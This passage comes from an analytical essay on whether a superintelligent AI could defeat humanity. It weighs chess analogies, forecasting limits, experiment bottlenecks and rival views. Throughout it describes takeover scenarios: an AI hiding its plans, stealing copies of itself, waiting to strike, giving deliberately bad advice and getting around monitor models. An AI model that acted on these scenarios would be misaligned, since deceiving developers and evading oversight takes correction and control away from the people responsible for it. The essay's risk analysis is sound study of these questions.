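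Unevenness also makes it harder to judge an AI's strength from its achievements. When Sable's story begins, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. That takes exceptional mathematical ability, but an uneven system could have it and still be poor at deceiving its developers or stealing a copy of itself.

### How much better it is possible to play

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that the world is too chaotic for very clever long-term plans to work. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, and beyond some point the best model is no better than a rule of thumb. Weather is the standard example. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast's range by only about 20 days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Similarly, an AI could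 be far better than people at analyzing a war or an election and still be unable to predict much further ahead.

Long plans also make training harder. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end, a system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A system rewarded only at the end would almost never get a signal to learn from. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

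A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so the essay would have to show that every such plan fails. This is a fair criticism of the confident title, but a workable plan doesn't help an AI much if it can't tell which plan will work.

A better reply is that the AI might not need to look far ahead, because resources and technology accumulate. A driver taking a friend to the airport can choose well at each intersection without forecasting the traffic. An AI that did somewhat better than its rivals every month could keep the money, computers and inventions it gained and use them the next month. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence could probably develop technology that would give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. The host compared this to people with guns fighting people with swords.

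How quickly such gains add up depends on the growth rate. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of humanity's resources. If its resources grow by 50% a year and humanity's by 5%, it needs about 19 years to catch up. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* mentions Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that could double within weeks given abundant robot labor. If the AI's resources doubled every four weeks while humanity's stayed the same, it would catch up in 40 weeks. But an AI in hiding doesn't have abundant robot labor, and people would notice the solar panels.

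Barak and Edelman expect AI to be good at hacking, technological research and making money, which are all ways to accumulate resources. This doesn't worry them because people would have the same tools. They therefore disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares less about chaos than about whether people can rely on AI that is nearly as strong as the AI opposing them.

The need for experiments could also slow an AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. The reviewer at Understanding AI replies that some systems, including living things, are too complicated for anyone to predict, however intelligent, so an AI would have to try things out in a laboratory. The reviewer also finds their guess hard to reconcile with the book's argument that nobody can predict what training an AI will produce.

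Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share *w* of the time goes to waiting and thinking becomes *k* times as fast, then

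overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

For an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as people, the waiting matters far more than the thinking:

| Share of research time spent waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |

But the share isn't fixed, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever researcher to reduce it. An AI could get more from existing data, replace slow tests with faster ones, run many tests at once, or build something that works whichever theory is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods. It is a rather mild example of removing a bottleneck, since the project still took 13 years instead of the planned 15.

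Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a closer case, in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each employee. The main finding was that computing power for experiments would probably limit progress, although the copies could learn a lot more from each experiment. Both sides of the debate therefore expect a speed-up but disagree about its size. The size probably varies a lot between fields, because a hacker can test an idea in seconds, while testing a drug on people may take years.

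### The size of humanity's head start

titotal, the amateur who beat Stockfish nine times out of ten with an extra queen, ran that experiment to answer an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought the details of the fight pointless to discuss because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur can beat Stockfish, given the queen. A rogue AI that people caught early might face all the world's armed forces while it still depended on humans for electricity and computers. As titotal put it, outthinking a missile on its way to the server farm would be hard.

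titotal is right that some head start is large enough to beat any level of skill. This refutes the claim that the more intelligent side must win whatever the position. It doesn't tell anyone how large the head start has to be, and titotal admits that the experiment says very little about what would count as a queen in a war with an AI. Having 30% more people would not be enough, since generals have often beaten larger armies. People would also need a larger head start against an opponent that, like Leela, had prepared for the handicap.

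titotal also concedes that hidden information, new technology, a wider choice of strategies and betrayal all favor the cleverer side. A chess player's pieces never refuse an order or change sides. Humanity consists of governments, companies and individuals with their own interests, and in RAND's exercise the players couldn't even agree on whom they were fighting. An AI could make such disagreements worse, or offer some people a share of what it gained.

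One of titotal's readers objected that a malevolent AI wouldn't announce itself when it was weakest. The fight in titotal's example begins early because people discover the AI, but an AI that can hide may choose when to start the fight, like a chess player who can wait to start the game until the opponent's queen is off the board. A forecaster who averages over all the positions an AI might be in would then underestimate its chances of winning, because the conflicts that happen would mostly be those it expected to win.

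Waiting has risks for the AI, however. If it has a 5% chance each month of being discovered or replaced, it has a 29% chance of lasting two years. At 1% a month, that chance rises to 79%. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may have to act while it is still weak or give up its goals. How well it can choose when to act therefore depends on how well people detect deception, which titotal's reader considered another contest of intelligence.

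The AI side might also have numbers in its favor. In the Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that humanity would be in trouble even if the AI systems coordinating to overthrow it had only human-like abilities in research and planning. With enough of these systems, humanity could lose its head start even if none of them were superintelligent.

### Other AIs and the off switch

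The reviewer at Understanding AI points out that anyone can avoid losing badly to a chess engine by running another copy of it and playing the copy's moves, which gives an expected score of 0.5. Barak and Edelman make the same point about a conflict with AI, in which people would have their own AI tools. If so, a forecaster should compare the best AI with people advised by the second-best AI, rather than with people alone.

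The gap between the best and second-best AI might be small. If the second-best were about 44 points behind, like one version of Stockfish compared with the next, its side would have an expected score of 0.44. The reviewer thinks the first superhuman AI will be only slightly better than the smartest people and that rival companies will catch up within months. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability.

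Barak and Edelman mention that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone. When they wrote, no major tournament for such teams seemed to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything. People who take an AI's advice about a conflict could likewise end up following advice they can't evaluate. This hardly matters in chess, because a copy of Stockfish won't deliberately recommend a bad move to help the other side, but a copy of a rogue AI might give bad advice for that reason.

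In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a thousand AIs are no help if none of them cares about people. They write that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal that left people a tenth of the universe, but that developers are nowhere near able to do this. The reviewer is more hopeful, because companies can already change a model's behavior with instructions and further training. Kraus adds that control over AI systems may not have to be perfect to prevent most of them from conspiring.

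People can also switch an AI off, which would win a war even though closing the laptop doesn't win a chess game against Stockfish. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an intelligent AI would hide its plans until it had copies running elsewhere, perhaps on stolen computers or in the data center of a rogue state. They also expect companies to be reluctant to shut down systems that earn them money.

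Kraus reads the Sable story as a list of points where people could have stopped the AI. Sable's developers could have taken its warning signs more seriously and kept it from stealing a copy of itself, and laboratories could have made it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap language models could also read everything a powerful AI writes and report suspicious plans. These measures can work long before the AI is strong enough for a fight, and a chess player has nothing comparable to use against Stockfish. But the measures work only if people put them in place in time, and an AI that understood them would look for ways around them.

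### One attempt or many

Chess players who lose can play again and try something else. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't be possible with superintelligence. Early airplane designers could learn from one another's crashes, but if a superintelligence gets out of control, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

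By contrast, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that if weak AI systems escape and spread first, people can build defenses and strengthen them as the systems improve. He worries more about measures that prevent every small failure, because the first AI to escape would then already be very strong.

How much people can learn from early AI systems depends on how similar those systems are to later ones. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They compare this to testing a spacecraft on Earth, which can't guarantee that it will survive near Mars. Kraus thinks they haven't shown that there will be such a sharp break between earlier and later systems. If ability rises in small steps, each system will be a fairly good guide to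 the next, and people will in effect get many attempts.

The AI side may get many attempts too. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* argues that at least one of the copies of superintelligent AI that people will run is practically certain to go rogue. If each rogue copy had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But failed attempts would warn people and lead to better defenses, so later attempts might have much less than a 1% chance.

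### What to estimate in place of a rating gap

Nobody can give humanity a rating, because it has never played this game. A forecaster would need to estimate several other quantities, for which the evidence is indirect:

| What to estimate | The nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| The chance that an AI has conflicting goals and acts on them | Tests of how AI systems behave |
| Its lead over people who have AI help, task by task | Trials of hacking, persuasion and research |
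| How much sooner it could develop a decisive technology | Engineering studies and past research projects |
| What it controls when people notice it | Security tests and past breaches |
| How many attempts each side gets | The number of such systems and how fast they improve |

Epoch AI suggests a more precise way to ask the question about technology. Engineers could estimate how much sooner a large number of AIs with human abilities would develop nanotechnology, then repeat the estimate for AIs that work a hundred times as fast. The answers would be rough, but they would be specific enough for a chemist to dispute, unlike the statement that the AI is very intelligent.

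The chance that all four premises hold is the product of their individual chances, each assuming the earlier premises hold. Premises at 32% each give an overall chance of 1%, and at 71% each they give 25%. To reach 99.5%, they must average about 99.9%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once put the journalist Kevin Roose's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%, which also requires that someone builds such an AI in Roose's lifetime. Seriously doubting just one premise is enough to bring the estimate far below Yudkowsky's.

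This arithmetic can also give too low a number if a forecaster treats the premises as independent, because they tend to hold or fail together. If developers can't control AI systems' goals, a conflict is more likely and the AIs advising people are also less trustworthy. If much better play is possible, the AI can probably overcome a larger head start. Humanity could also lose without all four premises holding, as in Karnofsky's scenario of coordinated human-level systems.

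### Different conclusions from the same games

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with titotal that Stockfish would beat Carlsen from the normal starting position and that titotal, starting with an extra queen, beat Stockfish. They disagree about which of these games a conflict with AI would resemble. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to avoid a fight until its starting position is good, while titotal imagines a fight that starts when people discover a rogue AI early. The reviewer at Understanding AI rejects chess as a model altogether because chess players see the whole board, know all the rules and start with equal resources.

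They also disagree about the burden of proof. Kraus grants that a superintelligence might beat humanity but objects that the book doesn't prove it would. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lack of a detailed plan is what one should expect when the other side is a much better planner. Their argument is reasonable if the AI's advantage is established, as Stockfish's is, but it gives a skeptic who disputes that advantage no reason to change their mind, because a forecast that a weaker player would lose would be no more detailed.

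Their probabilities differ partly because of the word "superintelligence." If an AI is by definition smarter than all of humanity together, it is hard to deny that it would be better at most of what decides a conflict. Kraus and the reviewer at Understanding AI say more about an AI that is only moderately superhuman and has rivals close behind it. Someone could consistently think that humanity would almost certainly lose to the AI in the book but would probably beat the first AI that tries to defeat it. That person's overall forecast would then depend on how much time people had between the two AIs and how they used it.
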